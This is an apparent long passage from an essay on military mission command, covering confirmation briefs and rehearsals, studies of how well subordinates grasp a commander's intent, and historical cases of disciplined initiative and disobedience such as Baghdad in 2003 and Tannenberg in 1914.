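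He also wrote that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, who was supposed to attack Mobile. Grant had described the armies as working together, but his letter had not listed this among Sherman's tasks. Sherman had found an implied task and told Grant about it. Grant wrote again on 19 April to say what each of them should do if the Confederates gave up one front to concentrate on the other, which served roughly the same purpose as asking about the bridge.

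Sherman had to change part of his plan almost at once, sending one of his armies by a different route because it had fewer troops than he had counted on. He still kept Johnston occupied, and took Atlanta on 2 September. But the Confederate army, by then under another general, got away, so Sherman had not fully achieved the first thing Grant asked for.

The letters worked as a check, since Grant could have corrected any misunderstanding weeks before the armies moved. It is less clear how much they contributed to the result, because the two men had fought together for two years and had discussed the coming campaign in person in March.

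### The Light Brigade, October 1854

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Lord Raglan commanded the British army at Balaclava from a ridge overlooking the battlefield. He saw Russian soldiers preparing to remove British guns from positions they had captured on nearby heights. He sent Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, a written order to "advance rapidly to the front", follow the enemy, and try to prevent them "carrying away the guns". The order did not identify the guns or the front.

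From the valley floor, Lucan could not see the captured guns. The obvious guns were a Russian battery at the far end. He asked Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, which guns Raglan meant. By Lucan's account, Nolan gestured down the valley and said the enemy and the guns were there. Lucan passed the order to Lord Cardigan, the commander of the Light Brigade, who objected that there were Russian guns in front and on both sides. Lucan answered that Raglan wanted the attack. About 670 men charged the battery, and more than 100 of them died.

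Lucan asked the right question, but he asked Nolan, a messenger, and only Raglan could have settled the matter. Historians still disagree about whether Nolan misunderstood the order himself or only pointed vaguely, and he was one of the first to die. A rider would have needed about a quarter of an hour each way to consult Raglan. The order was marked "Immediate", and the Russians might have removed the guns before the rider returned.

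Even so, Lucan and Cardigan had enough information to suspect a mistake. If either had stated the task and its purpose in one sentence, he would have said that the cavalry must charge the battery at the end of the valley to stop the Russians from taking it away, but the Russians were not removing that battery. Cardigan saw that the task was close to suicidal and objected, but neither man seems to have treated this as a sign that they had misread the order.

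### The cost in time

By Crissman's account, a confirmation brief takes a few minutes per subordinate and can prevent hours or days of wasted work. Rehearsals take much more time and resources. The most thorough, a full-dress rehearsal, involves every soldier and vehicle on similar ground, first in good light and then in poor visibility. It takes the most time, and moving that many people may attract the enemy's attention. The other kinds, from most to least demanding, are rehearsals with only the key leaders, on a terrain model, on a large sketch, on an ordinary map, and over the radio. The terrain model is the most popular. A backbrief needs the fewest resources of the four official types of rehearsal, and is often the only one a hurried unit can manage.

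When time is short, the Army advises rehearsing only the critical events, which the commander identifies by planning backwards from the end of the operation. The 1998 guide also suggests having a sergeant draw several large sketch maps while the commander is still giving the order, so they are ready for the briefings straight afterwards. It suggests that a commander who can't attend every subordinate's rehearsal go to the most important one and send senior staff to the others.

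Some units put more effort into rehearsals because their orders are rushed. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year and relies on them to make up for incomplete orders, according to *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* (Fawley, 2025).

When a headquarters spends too long on its own planning, its subordinates receive the order late and have less time to plan, so they have less to present at the backbrief. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use a third of the available time and leave the rest to the units below, but Pitts found that inexperienced staffs consistently failed to do this. A brigade can make the shortage worse by scheduling a large rehearsal for its own convenience, which uses up daylight that its companies need.

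Units often settle for the option that takes the least effort. In 1991 the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that 38 percent of task forces at the Army's training centers used backbriefs as their only form of rehearsal. Trainers thought this was a mistake, because talking through a plan uncovers fewer problems than acting it out. An artillery officer whose article appears on Magzter recalls that trainers at Fort Irwin told units for years, "That was a pretty good back-brief, but it sure wasn't a rehearsal." The 38 percent figure doesn't show whether units that relied only on backbriefs performed any worse.

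### Evidence from hospitals

There is little controlled military evidence on whether these briefings work. The nearest equivalent comes from medicine, where doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. The doctor going home knows things the incoming doctor will need overnight, and may be hard to reach by then.

I-PASS is a programme for improving these handovers. Its name is a mnemonic for what a handover should contain: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, which closely resembles a confirmation brief, the incoming doctor summarises what the other has said, asks questions, and restates the main things to do. The contingency plans, such as what to do if the patient's fever returns, are the medical version of the question about the bridge. I-PASS has no counterpart to the backbrief, because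 the incoming doctor doesn't go away to make a plan and then return to explain it.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested I-PASS with trainee doctors in nine North American children's hospitals. They measured errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the programme began and for six months after a six-month introduction. Research staff looked for errors on the wards and in the records, rather than relying on doctors to report their own mistakes.

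| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

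The study had no control group, so something else that changed over the same year could explain part of the improvement. The hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

The bigger problem for anyone interested in confirmation briefs is that every hospital adopted the whole programme. Besides the mnemonic, trainees got a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer course. Senior doctors learned to watch handovers and give feedback, and a publicity campaign with posters encouraged everyone to keep using the programme. Both written and spoken handovers improved in several ways. No group of doctors used the restating alone or the rest of the programme without it, so the restating might account for most of the gain or almost none of it.

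## How often subordinates act as their commander meant

The I-PASS study counted errors, so its results don't show how often the incoming doctor did what the outgoing one would have wanted. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, tested the military version of that question. He showed company commanders a situation their orders didn't cover, asked what they would do, and compared their answers with what their battalion commanders had expected.

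### Four battalions, two surprises

Shattuck's 2000 article *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes the procedure. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armor, one mechanized infantry, and a cavalry squadron, the cavalry's equivalent of a battalion. Each received a brigade order and maps from a scenario the Army had used at the National Training Center. In the scenario, the battalion had to defend an area and be ready to counterattack.

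The battalion commander and staff had a week to write an order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, and briefed them back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent, while the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one report, something blocked the company from doing its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the intent statement contained enough information to guide the captain in both cases.

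In one study, a battalion commander read reports and said how the company commanders should respond. Each company commander then read the same reports and thought aloud on video, and the battalion commander watched the tapes and decided whether their answers matched the ones he had given. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, add that former battalion commanders also watched the tapes as neutral observers.

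These were easy conditions by military standards. Nobody was tired or under fire, and everyone had days to think about the order. The captains had also already given their backbriefs, so any misunderstanding found in the test was one the backbrief had missed.

### Seventeen, fourteen or eleven

Sixteen captains each answered two reports. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers as matching their intent, but Shattuck discounted six of these. In three, the captain stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because the captain had misread the information. In the other three, the captain's action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the captain was "thinking along the right lines".

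| Which answers count as a match | Episodes out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All those the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without the three lucky matches | 14 | 44% |
| The same, also without the three different actions | 11 | 34% |

Shattuck and Woods use 34 percent as their main result. Removing the lucky matches makes sense, because a captain who gets the right answer by misreading the situation can't be relied on next time. Removing the other three seems harder to justify. If a commander sees an unexpected action and is satisfied with it, the intent statement has arguably served its purpose. However, battalion commanders may have been generous to their own captains, which would favor the stricter count.

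Keith Stewart, the Canadian defence scientist who distinguished intent as a boundary from intent as a single solution, raises a broader objection in his chapter of Stouffer and Farley. He points out that the battalion commanders seem to have judged whether an answer matched their own course of action, not whether it fell within their intent. Some of the 15 answers they rejected might have passed the second, looser test, so even 53 percent may be too low.

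Shattuck's test fits his aim, which was for subordinates to respond as their commander would if the commander could see what they see. Such responses make it easier to coordinate several companies, since each can predict what the others will do. But an army that wants captains to find their own solutions would need a different test. Stewart suggests that if someone repeated the experiment in such an army, more of the answers might pass.

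### What the captains did differently

The captains who matched their commander's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and acknowledged they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The unsuccessful captains generally didn't mention the intent statement, but many of their other mistakes had little to do with intent. One wanted to move the company to a new position when there wasn't time, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way. A few refused to act until they had more information. Others didn't use the information they had about the enemy. Some stuck to their assigned mission after a major event nearby had put the battalion's larger goal at risk. In a few cases the captain and the battalion commander disagreed about what a doctrinal term such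 as "delay" meant.

So the match rate depends on more than understanding, since a captain can understand the intent perfectly and still choose a bad way to carry it out. Shattuck doesn't report how many failures came from misunderstanding and how many from bad choices, which makes it hard to know how much a better intent statement, or a better check on it, could have helped.

Shattuck and Woods compare these mistakes to those of nuclear plant operators. Woods and other colleagues had found that some operators kept following a procedure after events had made it unsuitable, while others improvised without the knowledge or guidance to do it well. Telling operators to follow the rules more closely would reduce poor improvisation but make them more likely to stick with unsuitable procedures.

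The senior commanders deserve some of the blame too. The Army then taught officers to include a method in their intent statements, and Shattuck and Woods found that the battalion commanders' methods were often very specific. They compare such a statement to a marked path, which works if the path is clear or someone has planned for the obstacle, but not if something unexpected blocks the way. This seems slightly at odds with the claim that every statement contained enough information to answer the reports. Perhaps the purpose was there but buried in instructions, as it was in many of the statements Gary Klein collected.

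### What the experiment leaves open

The test's biggest weakness is that it had no comparison group. Every captain received an intent statement and gave a backbrief, so nobody knows how captains would have done without them. The practices may have raised the rate greatly, say from 10 percent to 34 percent, or they may have had no effect that the test could detect.

The sample was also small. If the 32 episodes were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 34 percent figure would run from about 20 to 52 percent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the episodes weren't fully independent: each captain supplied two of them and each battalion commander judged eight.

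The captains had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck saw no sign that longer service helped. This is surprising if, as Pigeau and McCann argue, people absorb a commander's unspoken expectations slowly by working together. But with only 16 captains, the study could have missed a weak or moderate effect. Captains who had served longer also may not have heard their commander explain more decisions.

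The battalions belonged to the US Army of the 1990s. Officers today have different doctrine and better communications, and it isn't clear in which direction these changes would shift the result. Nobody seems to have published a replication, so a single experiment on four battalions is still the most direct evidence on the question.

### Other ways to measure understanding

Later researchers mostly tested whether people understood the intent and didn't ask them to make a full decision. In 2007, Geoffrey Hone and colleagues proposed a method closer to Shattuck's. The senior commander would read the subordinates' orders and judge whether those orders used the available forces to best serve the commander's intent. This would avoid Stewart's objection, because any good plan could pass, but Hone and colleagues hadn't tried it yet.

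In an Australian Army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy gave brigade commanders and their subordinates one-sentence descriptions of unexpected events, each with four possible reactions, and asked them to rank the reactions by how well they fitted the commander's intent. Too few people took part for a statistical analysis. In one scenario, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another but not with their superior. Subordinates who compare notes after a briefing could easily mistake such agreement for a sign that they have understood the intent.

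*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) also used rankings, in a simulated police task. It measured how closely the subordinate's ranking of the options correlated with the leader's, and found that the rankings agreed more when the leader's values were explicit. A ranking is more informative than a yes-or-no match because it shows whether the leader's favourite came second or last on the subordinate's list.

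Other researchers tested staff with true/false statements about what the commander wanted. Andrew Leggatt did this with more than 100 staff during Multinational Experiment 3, an exercise for a headquarters with members in several countries. The commander helped to write the statements. Staff in countries where English isn't the main language did worse, but were just as confident as everyone else.

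The teams that worked most closely with the commander did best because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart thinks this may be because orders focus on what a commander wants, so subordinates have to work out what the commander doesn't want. Klein's results make this plausible, because only five of his 35 intent statements mentioned an outcome to avoid.

Farrell's *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (2004) studied the same exercise. According to Stewart, participants answered about 70 percent of the true/false statements correctly. Guessing alone would score about 50 percent on such a test, so the result is less impressive than it looks beside Shattuck's 34 percent. Farrell also asked each team how consistent the other teams' actions were with the commander's intent, and rated the headquarters' common intent overall as between medium and low.

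The staff also failed to produce the order that the exercise was supposed to end with. They were using an unfamiliar planning method with too little training, and officers from different countries disagreed about how closely the commander should be involved, so their poor grasp of the intent may not have caused the failure. The commander's first guidance also mostly repeated the strategic objectives, so it may not have contained much intent to understand.

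### The Singapore experiment

The clearest numbers come from a joint US and Singaporean experiment in October 2006, reported in *Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007). The researchers ran a simulated peace enforcement operation twice, with a coalition headquarters and two brigades. One group had only basic tools such as email, text chat and a shared drive, and talked face to face when members were in the same place. The other group also had video calls, shared maps, whiteboards and documents several people could edit at once. The researchers expected the better-equipped group to understand more.

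In each run, participants judged 24 statements, eight each at the start, middle and end. One true statement was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted the commander's wish to avoid civilian casualties. One false statement was that it would suit the commander for the task force to get media credit for recapturing a naval facility.

Thomas and colleagues scored the answers with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to answer "true". The score, called sensitivity, is

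d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true statements a person accepts, F is the share of false statements the person accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores zero.

The group with basic tools averaged 1.35, and the group with the full set averaged 0.49. Someone who gets three-quarters of both the true and the false statements right would score roughly 1.35, while 0.49 corresponds to about 60 percent. The analysis covered 21 people from one run and 23 from the other, and the difference is too large to put down to chance.

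The experiment can't show whether video calls damage understanding, because the groups also differed in other ways. About two-thirds of the group with basic tools had served in peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with 18 percent of those in the other group who answered the question. The group with basic tools also had a different commander, who had a stronger presence in the headquarters and appointed a "crisis manager" to make sure everyone understood the intent, largely through face-to-face meetings and emails. That appointment might have affected understanding more than the software did.

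The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, although one understood much less. Together with Leggatt's finding about language, this suggests that asking subordinates whether they have understood is a poor way to check. However, the most accurate team in Leggatt's headquarters was also the most confident.

The statements may also have measured more than understanding of the commander's intent. Thomas and colleagues treat knowing the intent and knowing the current situation as more or less interchangeable, and they revised the statements as events unfolded. Someone who understood what the commander wanted but had missed the latest news might have failed a question.

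### Answering separately, then comparing

Shattuck turned his experiment into a training method. The commander issues an order, and the subordinates write their own and brief them back as usual. The executive officer, the unit's second-in-command, then writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded early but the intent still applies. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do. The subordinates separately do the same, and then everyone watches the recordings together.

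The executive officer leads the discussion and has to do more than check whether the actions match. Shattuck wanted to find out whether people understand doctrine differently, whether some are much less comfortable with uncertainty than others, and whether they rely too much on the written order. He also thought the method would fill a gap in officers' education, because Army schools taught them to write intent statements but gave them almost no practice in interpreting one after the situation had changed.

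This is a harder test than restating the intent in a confirmation brief, because the plan no longer fits and the subordinate has to use the intent to decide what to do.

Having the commander and captain record their answers and reasons separately is also better than having the commander simply ask, "What will you do if the bridge is gone?" Suppose the captain from the river example answers, "Stay on the hill." The battalion commander also wanted the company to stay, to keep enemy observers away, and moves on to the next captain. But the captain would stay only because the order was to hold the hill. If they had recorded their reasons separately, they would have seen the difference, which would matter as soon as somebody found the ford. Committing to an answer before hearing the captain's also makes it harder for the commander to decide afterwards that the captain's answer was the intended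 one all along.

Shattuck predicted that the method would "dramatically improve" how units use intent, but he didn't test it. A unit that used it carelessly might teach captains to guess the commander's favourite solution, even when the commander would have accepted several.

British researchers built a similar computer-based exercise called ComITT, the Commander's Intent Training Tool. Up to four trainees write orders based on a higher headquarters' order, receive an update, and may then revise them. They also answer questions about their priorities and about how sure they are that the others read the intent the same way. The trainer compares the answers by eye, and there is no set solution. People who tried the prototype, including at the Sandhurst military academy, found it valuable, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a measured improvement would be.

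### Two hours with a card

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, measured a change. They designed a folding, pocket-sized card for company commanders to use in spare moments in the field. The commander invents a scenario, asks subordinates "what if" questions, and discusses their answers and reasons with them.

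The sample scenario is personal rather than tactical. A soldier with marital problems is performing well on deployment, and a comrade returns from leave having seen the soldier's wife flirting in a bar. The leader asks what the subordinates would do, then changes a detail, such as whether the soldier is due for leave soon. No order would cover this, so the answers depend on what the subordinates know about the commander's values.

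The researchers tried the method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Some teams were the actual leaders of a company. Others were randomly grouped captains on a course, with one playing the company commander. After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, the subordinates' answers matched their leader's more closely than before, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Average ratings for satisfaction and usefulness were about 3.7 out of 5.

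The study had no control group, so the answers might also have converged after an hour's conversation about anything. The researchers had told the leaders to use the scenarios to emphasize the points that mattered most to them, which made some improvement likely. Both sets of answers came from a single session, so the study could not show whether the gain would last until the next exercise or whether it would improve any soldier's decisions during one.

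## Acting when orders no longer fit

A few of the captains in Shattuck's experiment refused to act until they had more information, and some stuck to a mission that nearby events had made obsolete. Under current U.S. Army doctrine, both groups would have been neglecting their duty to exercise disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation, then take whatever action will achieve the commander's intent, and report when they can.

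### When the duty applies

The Army says initiative is "required, not just permitted" when a subordinate has no orders, has orders that no longer apply, or meets a sudden opportunity or threat. Opportunities are probably the most demanding, because nothing has gone wrong. A captain whose attack is going to plan is supposed to drop the plan if a much better chance of success appears, so the captain has to keep looking for one while carrying out a plan that works.

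Before departing from an order, subordinates should consider at least whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of desynchronising the wider operation, in which units rely on each other's timing or position.

Securing the ford clearly serves the brigade's intent, but the captain at the river will find its effect on the wider operation much harder to judge. For example, the artillery may be planning to shell the ford at two in the morning, and the captain cannot know that from the hill.

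How much subordinates should do on their own depends mainly on urgency. If there is time, they should try to tell the commander about the new situation and recommend a course of action, so that the commander can work out what it means for other units and send help. If they can't reach the commander, or the opportunity will soon be gone, they must depart from their orders. The captain should therefore report the ford and propose to secure it if the radio works, and otherwise send the runners and start moving without waiting for them to return.

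### When in doubt, act

Subordinates often can't tell whether they have time to call their commander. If they are unsure whether to call or to depart from orders and seize a fleeting opportunity, the Army's default is that they "should act, if they can do so within their commander's intent".

Many civilian employers would tell a junior employee to ask first when in doubt. The Army's reasons for preferring action are fairly clear from a passage it reprints from its 1941 field manual, which warned that inaction and neglected opportunities would bring more severe censure than an error of judgement. If a company marches to the wrong ford, it can march back, but it can't recover a night spent waiting for a reply. Requiring subordinates to ask whenever they are in doubt would also send commanders a stream of questions when they are busiest.

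The argument is weaker for mistakes that nobody can undo. If the captain were deciding whether to blow up a bridge, waiting an hour for an answer might do much less harm than guessing wrong. The default makes no exception for such cases, although the Army separately tells commanders to avoid gambles, meaning decisions that risk the force without reasonable information about the outcome. A fuller rule would weigh the drawbacks of asking against the likelihood and severity of a mistake, as theorists of AI systems do when they model the same choice.

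The default also covers only doubt about whether to call. It assumes that the subordinate already knows the intent well enough to tell whether an action fits it. The default doesn't permit a captain to guess if they know only the battalion's intent and so can't tell whether a ford would do instead of the bridge.

The weakness of this default is that subordinates judge for themselves whether they are within the intent. Shattuck's captains often got this wrong, and the Singapore experiment suggests that confidence is a poor guide. A subordinate who is confident but wrong would not call under either this default or the opposite one, so only an earlier check on understanding could help.

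### Proceeding unless told no

The Army recommends a milder practice for everyday use. As far as possible, subordinates report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander specifically denies permission. If a captain asks for permission, the company waits for an answer. If the captain instead reports, "I am moving two platoons to the ford at half past one," the commander has until then to object, and a commander who agrees doesn't need to reply.

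The Army wants subordinates to do this routinely rather than wait for a crisis or a breakdown in communications to learn how. Commanders see how their subordinates decide, and subordinates learn which decisions their commander will support. But silence can also mean that the message never arrived, or that a staff officer received it but didn't pass it on. The practice is therefore safer if the subordinate gets an acknowledgement, even one that expresses no opinion.

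A famous American example is the second "thunder run", an armoured attack into Baghdad on 7 April 2003, which Wright (2013) includes in *16 Cases of Mission Command*. Colonel David Perkins, who commanded a brigade south of the city, wanted to drive to Saddam Hussein's palaces and stay there to show Iraqis that the government was finished. On 6 April the corps commander, Lieutenant General William Wallace, rejected the idea because he feared that the Iraqis would cut the brigade's supply route. He told the division to attack as far as a road junction in the west of the city and then come back.

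Perkins prepared for both versions. He set four conditions for staying, including an open supply route and enough fuel and ammunition. About an hour into the attack, he radioed the assistant division commander that resistance was lighter than on the first raid two days earlier and that he could meet the conditions. The assistant commander gave no definite answer, but told him to keep advancing and see how the fight developed. Perkins turned towards the palaces and took them within about an hour.

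Wallace learned of this from a tracking screen and was stunned. After a long silence he approved it. The brigade then nearly had to withdraw. A rocket hit its headquarters and killed three soldiers, and Iraqi fighters destroyed five trucks in the first supply convoy, killing two more. Perkins told his tank crews to switch off their engines to save fuel, and the supplies reached them shortly before sunset. Wallace let the brigade stay the night, and the government collapsed soon afterwards.

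Wallace, the corps commander, later praised Perkins for taking advantage of the situation, and the Army teaches the episode as a model of disciplined initiative. It's a doubtful model of proceeding unless told no, because Wallace had considered the plan and rejected it the day before. The new information was that resistance was lighter, and the radios worked, so Perkins could have told Wallace. If the supply trucks hadn't got through, the Army might now teach the same decision as overreach. The source is also not neutral, because Perkins wrote the collection's foreword and by then was the lieutenant general in charge of the command that published it.

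### How tight the control should be

Subordinates using their initiative must also stay within the law, the rules of engagement and the Army's ethical code, however good their purpose. Within those limits, commanders decide how much freedom to give. They weigh training, trust, risk, legal or ethical ambiguity, the enemy's strength, the unit's cohesion and how well people understand the situation. A commander would control a newly formed unit more closely than an experienced one, and would control both more closely if it was unclear which local people were combatants.

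The need for synchronisation varies even within an operation. In an air assault, helicopters carry infantry to a landing site, usually while artillery and other aircraft suppress the enemy with fire. Suppose a lieutenant in the second wave sees a better field nearby and persuades the pilot to land there. This might serve the commander's intent but put the platoon under its own side's shells. The air movement and landing need precise timing, but the Army notes that the plan for the fighting afterwards needs less detail. Once on the ground, the lieutenant can use far more judgement.

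In a pursuit, the aim is to stop a retreating enemy from recovering. If a company finds an unguarded road leading behind the enemy, its captain should normally take it and report on the way, because nearby units depend much less on where the company is at a particular minute. A headquarters that insisted on keeping every unit in step would probably lose the opportunity. The captain and the lieutenant apply the same two tests, but the risk of disrupting other units is much higher during the landing.

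The captain at the river is in a harder position, because the Army gives river crossings as an example of an operation that may need centralised control. Engineers, bridging equipment, tanks and artillery have to arrive in the right sequence, so an unannounced move would do more harm and the runners matter more. But the Army insists that subordinates must use initiative when their orders stop making sense, even in a tightly controlled operation.

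### "Disciplined disobedience"

In May 2017 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the idea a more provocative name, "disciplined disobedience." He expected that units in future wars would often be out of contact with their headquarters, and he wanted officers who knew when to disobey. *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports his example of a young officer who has orders to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy, but finds that the enemy is on Hill 102. Milley said the officer should take Hill 102 and shouldn't have to call back and ask.

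*Three Things the Army Chief of Staff Wants You to Know* (Barno and Bensahel, 2017) traces the name to the "selective disobedience" that an earlier chief of staff endorsed in the late 1970s. It also quotes Milley's condition that anyone who disobeys must be "morally and ethically correct". Milley defended the idea again in January 2019, according to *Trump's Pick for Joint Chiefs Praises Allies, Kurds, Mattis Strategy* (Breaking Defense, 2019).

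Milley went a little further than the manual that the Army published two years later. Under the manual, an officer with time and a working radio should try to report the change and recommend Hill 102. Reporting matters because Hill 101 may have had another purpose that the order didn't mention, such as protecting another company's route. Milley was mainly arguing against the habit of asking permission for everything, and he admitted that the Army micromanaged in practice.

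He was less clear about what would happen to an officer who chose the wrong hill. He said commanders should give subordinates a task and a purpose and trust them, but also "If they fail, you fire them." Breaking Defense (2017) found the message mixed. Under the manual, commanders should support subordinates who make mistakes in good faith, though this advice applies to training before a unit goes into combat. An officer who expects to be fired for one bad guess has a strong reason to call for instructions whenever in doubt, whatever the default is.

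Refusing an unlawful order is different from departing from an order that no longer fits, although soldiers could call both disobedience. US military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders, and courts presume that an order is lawful. The presumption doesn't apply to a plainly criminal order, such as one to shoot prisoners. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can't use it as a defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful.

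The officer at Hill 101 disobeys the wording of the order to give the commander what the commander wants. If the officer reaches the commander by phone and the commander still wants Hill 101, the officer has to take it. The soldier told to shoot prisoners already knows what the commander wants, and must refuse however often the commander repeats the order.

Milley's later conduct doesn't fit either description neatly. According to a Lawfare discussion of a *New Yorker* article, he resolved as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to thwart any order from President Trump to deploy troops domestically or to attack Iran without sufficient provocation. Any justification for this would have to come from law or ethics, because disciplined disobedience only lets a subordinate disobey an order to achieve the superior's purpose another way.

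### Sicily, 1943

On the night of 9 July 1943, about 3,400 American paratroopers flew to Sicily ahead of the Allied landings. Their main job was to take high ground behind the beaches at Gela and block enemy reserves. Strong winds and inexperienced aircrews scattered them across the south-east of the island, some of them 65 miles from their target. Their commander, Colonel James Gavin, later estimated that perhaps 12 percent landed near the right place. A short history on the U.S. Army's website gives a figure of about half.

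Before take-off, Gavin had given the men a note telling them to attack the enemy violently and "Destroy him wherever found." They had also trained in night navigation, cutting telephone lines and using captured weapons. So small groups that were lost still ambushed patrols, set up roadblocks and cut wires. Gavin walked through the night with a handful of men, and on the second day found about 250 paratroopers dug into a tomato field, where another officer had told them to stop. He ordered them forward, and with help from naval guns and artillery they held a ridge against German tanks that might otherwise have reached the beaches.

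The Army presents this as a triumph of initiative, and its official history partly supports that view. *The First Day*, a chapter on 10 July, credits the paratroopers and Allied bombing with cutting almost all the telephone lines, so many Axis units never received an order for a coordinated attack on the beachhead. But the paratroopers made up for only part of the failure. They "had not seriously interfered" with the movement of enemy units, and their absence from the high ground left the centre of the landing exposed.

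The other side also used initiative, with worse results. General Conrath, who commanded the German Hermann Goering Division, lost contact with his superiors early that morning. He followed the established plan for defending the island, told a liaison officer his intentions by phone, and attacked. Little of this seems to conflict with US doctrine. But he didn't know that his corps was planning a combined attack, and the Axis units attacked at different times and places and failed.

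Gavin's men and Conrath both seem to have understood what their own side wanted, but Conrath depended more on what other units did. The drop had already wrecked the paratroopers' plan, and a dozen men could cut a telephone line without knowing what the next dozen were doing. Conrath needed the other units to attack with him, and however much initiative he took, he couldn't know when they would.

### Sinai, 1956

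The Israeli army that invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula in October 1956 gave its commanders unusual freedom. Analysts called its early command system "optional control", and *The rise and decline of 'optional control' in the IDF* traces the term's history. Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, also strongly emphasized speed (Shamir 2025, *Theater Commander*). He said he could show a commander the Suez Canal on a map, tell him to be there in 48 hours, and forbid him to ask for more men, weapons or vehicles on the way.

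Israel won the campaign quickly, but these orders left Dayan with very little influence over the fighting. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later blamed the emphasis on improvisation and the lack of a firm controlling hand, which had given the army a limitless "capacity for misadventure".

The orders seem to be mostly at fault. The commanders knew where to go and by when, but their orders gave them little reason to help one another. The watching brigade also showed too little initiative. Under the US tests, it had an obvious opportunity and should have offered to join in.

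The fight at the Mitla Pass was a more serious failure. Israel opened the campaign by dropping 395 paratroopers just east of the pass, far behind Egyptian lines, as Hammel describes. Colonel Ariel Sharon, their brigade commander, joined them overland, and the pass appeared to be empty. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, he asked to take it, but the General Staff told him to stay where he was and repeated the order the next morning. Sharon then got a visiting staff officer's permission to send a patrol, but sent a much stronger force. Egyptian soldiers were hiding in the sides of the pass, and 38 Israelis died in an action that did nothing for the campaign.

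Sharon didn't know why his brigade was there. Israel had secretly agreed to give Britain and France a pretext for intervening near the canal, and the paratroopers only had to be close enough to provide one. He thought the purpose was to advance, so an order to sit outside an empty pass made no sense to him. Headquarters could hardly have explained without spreading the secret, so this was partly a failure to convey intent. But Sharon also made a bad decision with the information he had. He could reach his superiors, they had twice refused to let him advance, and nothing had changed to justify a different answer.

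### Steinmetz, 1870, and François, 1914

Sharon had at least not been told the purpose of his orders. It's less clear that General Karl von Steinmetz had that excuse. He commanded the smallest of three German armies at the start of the Franco-Prussian War. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, hoped to hold the French near the river Saar while the other two armies closed in on them. Steinmetz was supposed to wait, but he moved his army onto roads that Moltke had reserved for the neighbouring army. On 6 August 1870 one of his divisions attacked the French on the heights at Spicheren, and other units marched towards the sound of the guns. The Prussians won, with about 4,900 casualties to the French 4,000, but the French withdrew before Moltke could trap them.

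Twelve days later, at Gravelotte, Moltke wanted Steinmetz to hold back while the main attack developed further north. Steinmetz sent infantry, guns and even cavalry across a ravine into heavy French fire, with terrible losses. The king removed him from command in September.

Moltke seems to have explained little of his larger plan before Spicheren, so a clearer statement of intent might have kept Steinmetz off his neighbour's roads. It probably wouldn't have changed much at Gravelotte, where Steinmetz had been told his army's role and still attacked. Both actions fail the US test that the benefit must outweigh the disruption. Steinmetz treated any chance to fight as an opportunity, even when the plan depended on his waiting.

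General Hermann von François understood his commander's intent but disliked it. In August 1914 he led a corps in East Prussia under General Maximilian von Prittwitz, who wanted to meet the invading Russians further back, behind the river Angerapp. François didn't want to give up German soil, so he advanced almost to the frontier and attacked at Stallupönen on 17 August. When Prittwitz ordered him to break off, he replied that he would once he had beaten the Russians. He took about 3,000 prisoners and withdrew that night. The harm was limited, but he had risked a large part of the army to pursue his own aim.

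Eleven days later François disobeyed again, at the battle of Tannenberg. Prittwitz had lost his post, and the new commanders, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, were trying to surround the Russian Second Army. Ludendorff ordered François to turn north-east to help a German division in trouble. François kept most of his corps moving east, across the Russians' line of retreat. This completed the encirclement, and the Germans took about 92,000 prisoners.

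François had the same temperament and was in touch with his superiors on both days. At Stallupönen he replaced the commander's aim with his own, which disciplined initiative never allows. At Tannenberg he shared the aim and rejected only the method, so his decision is much easier to defend. It was still a considerable risk. Ludendorff had a sensible reason for his order, and if the Russians had broken through the struggling division, François would have been in the wrong place to stop them.

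## How mission command has worked in the armies that adopted it

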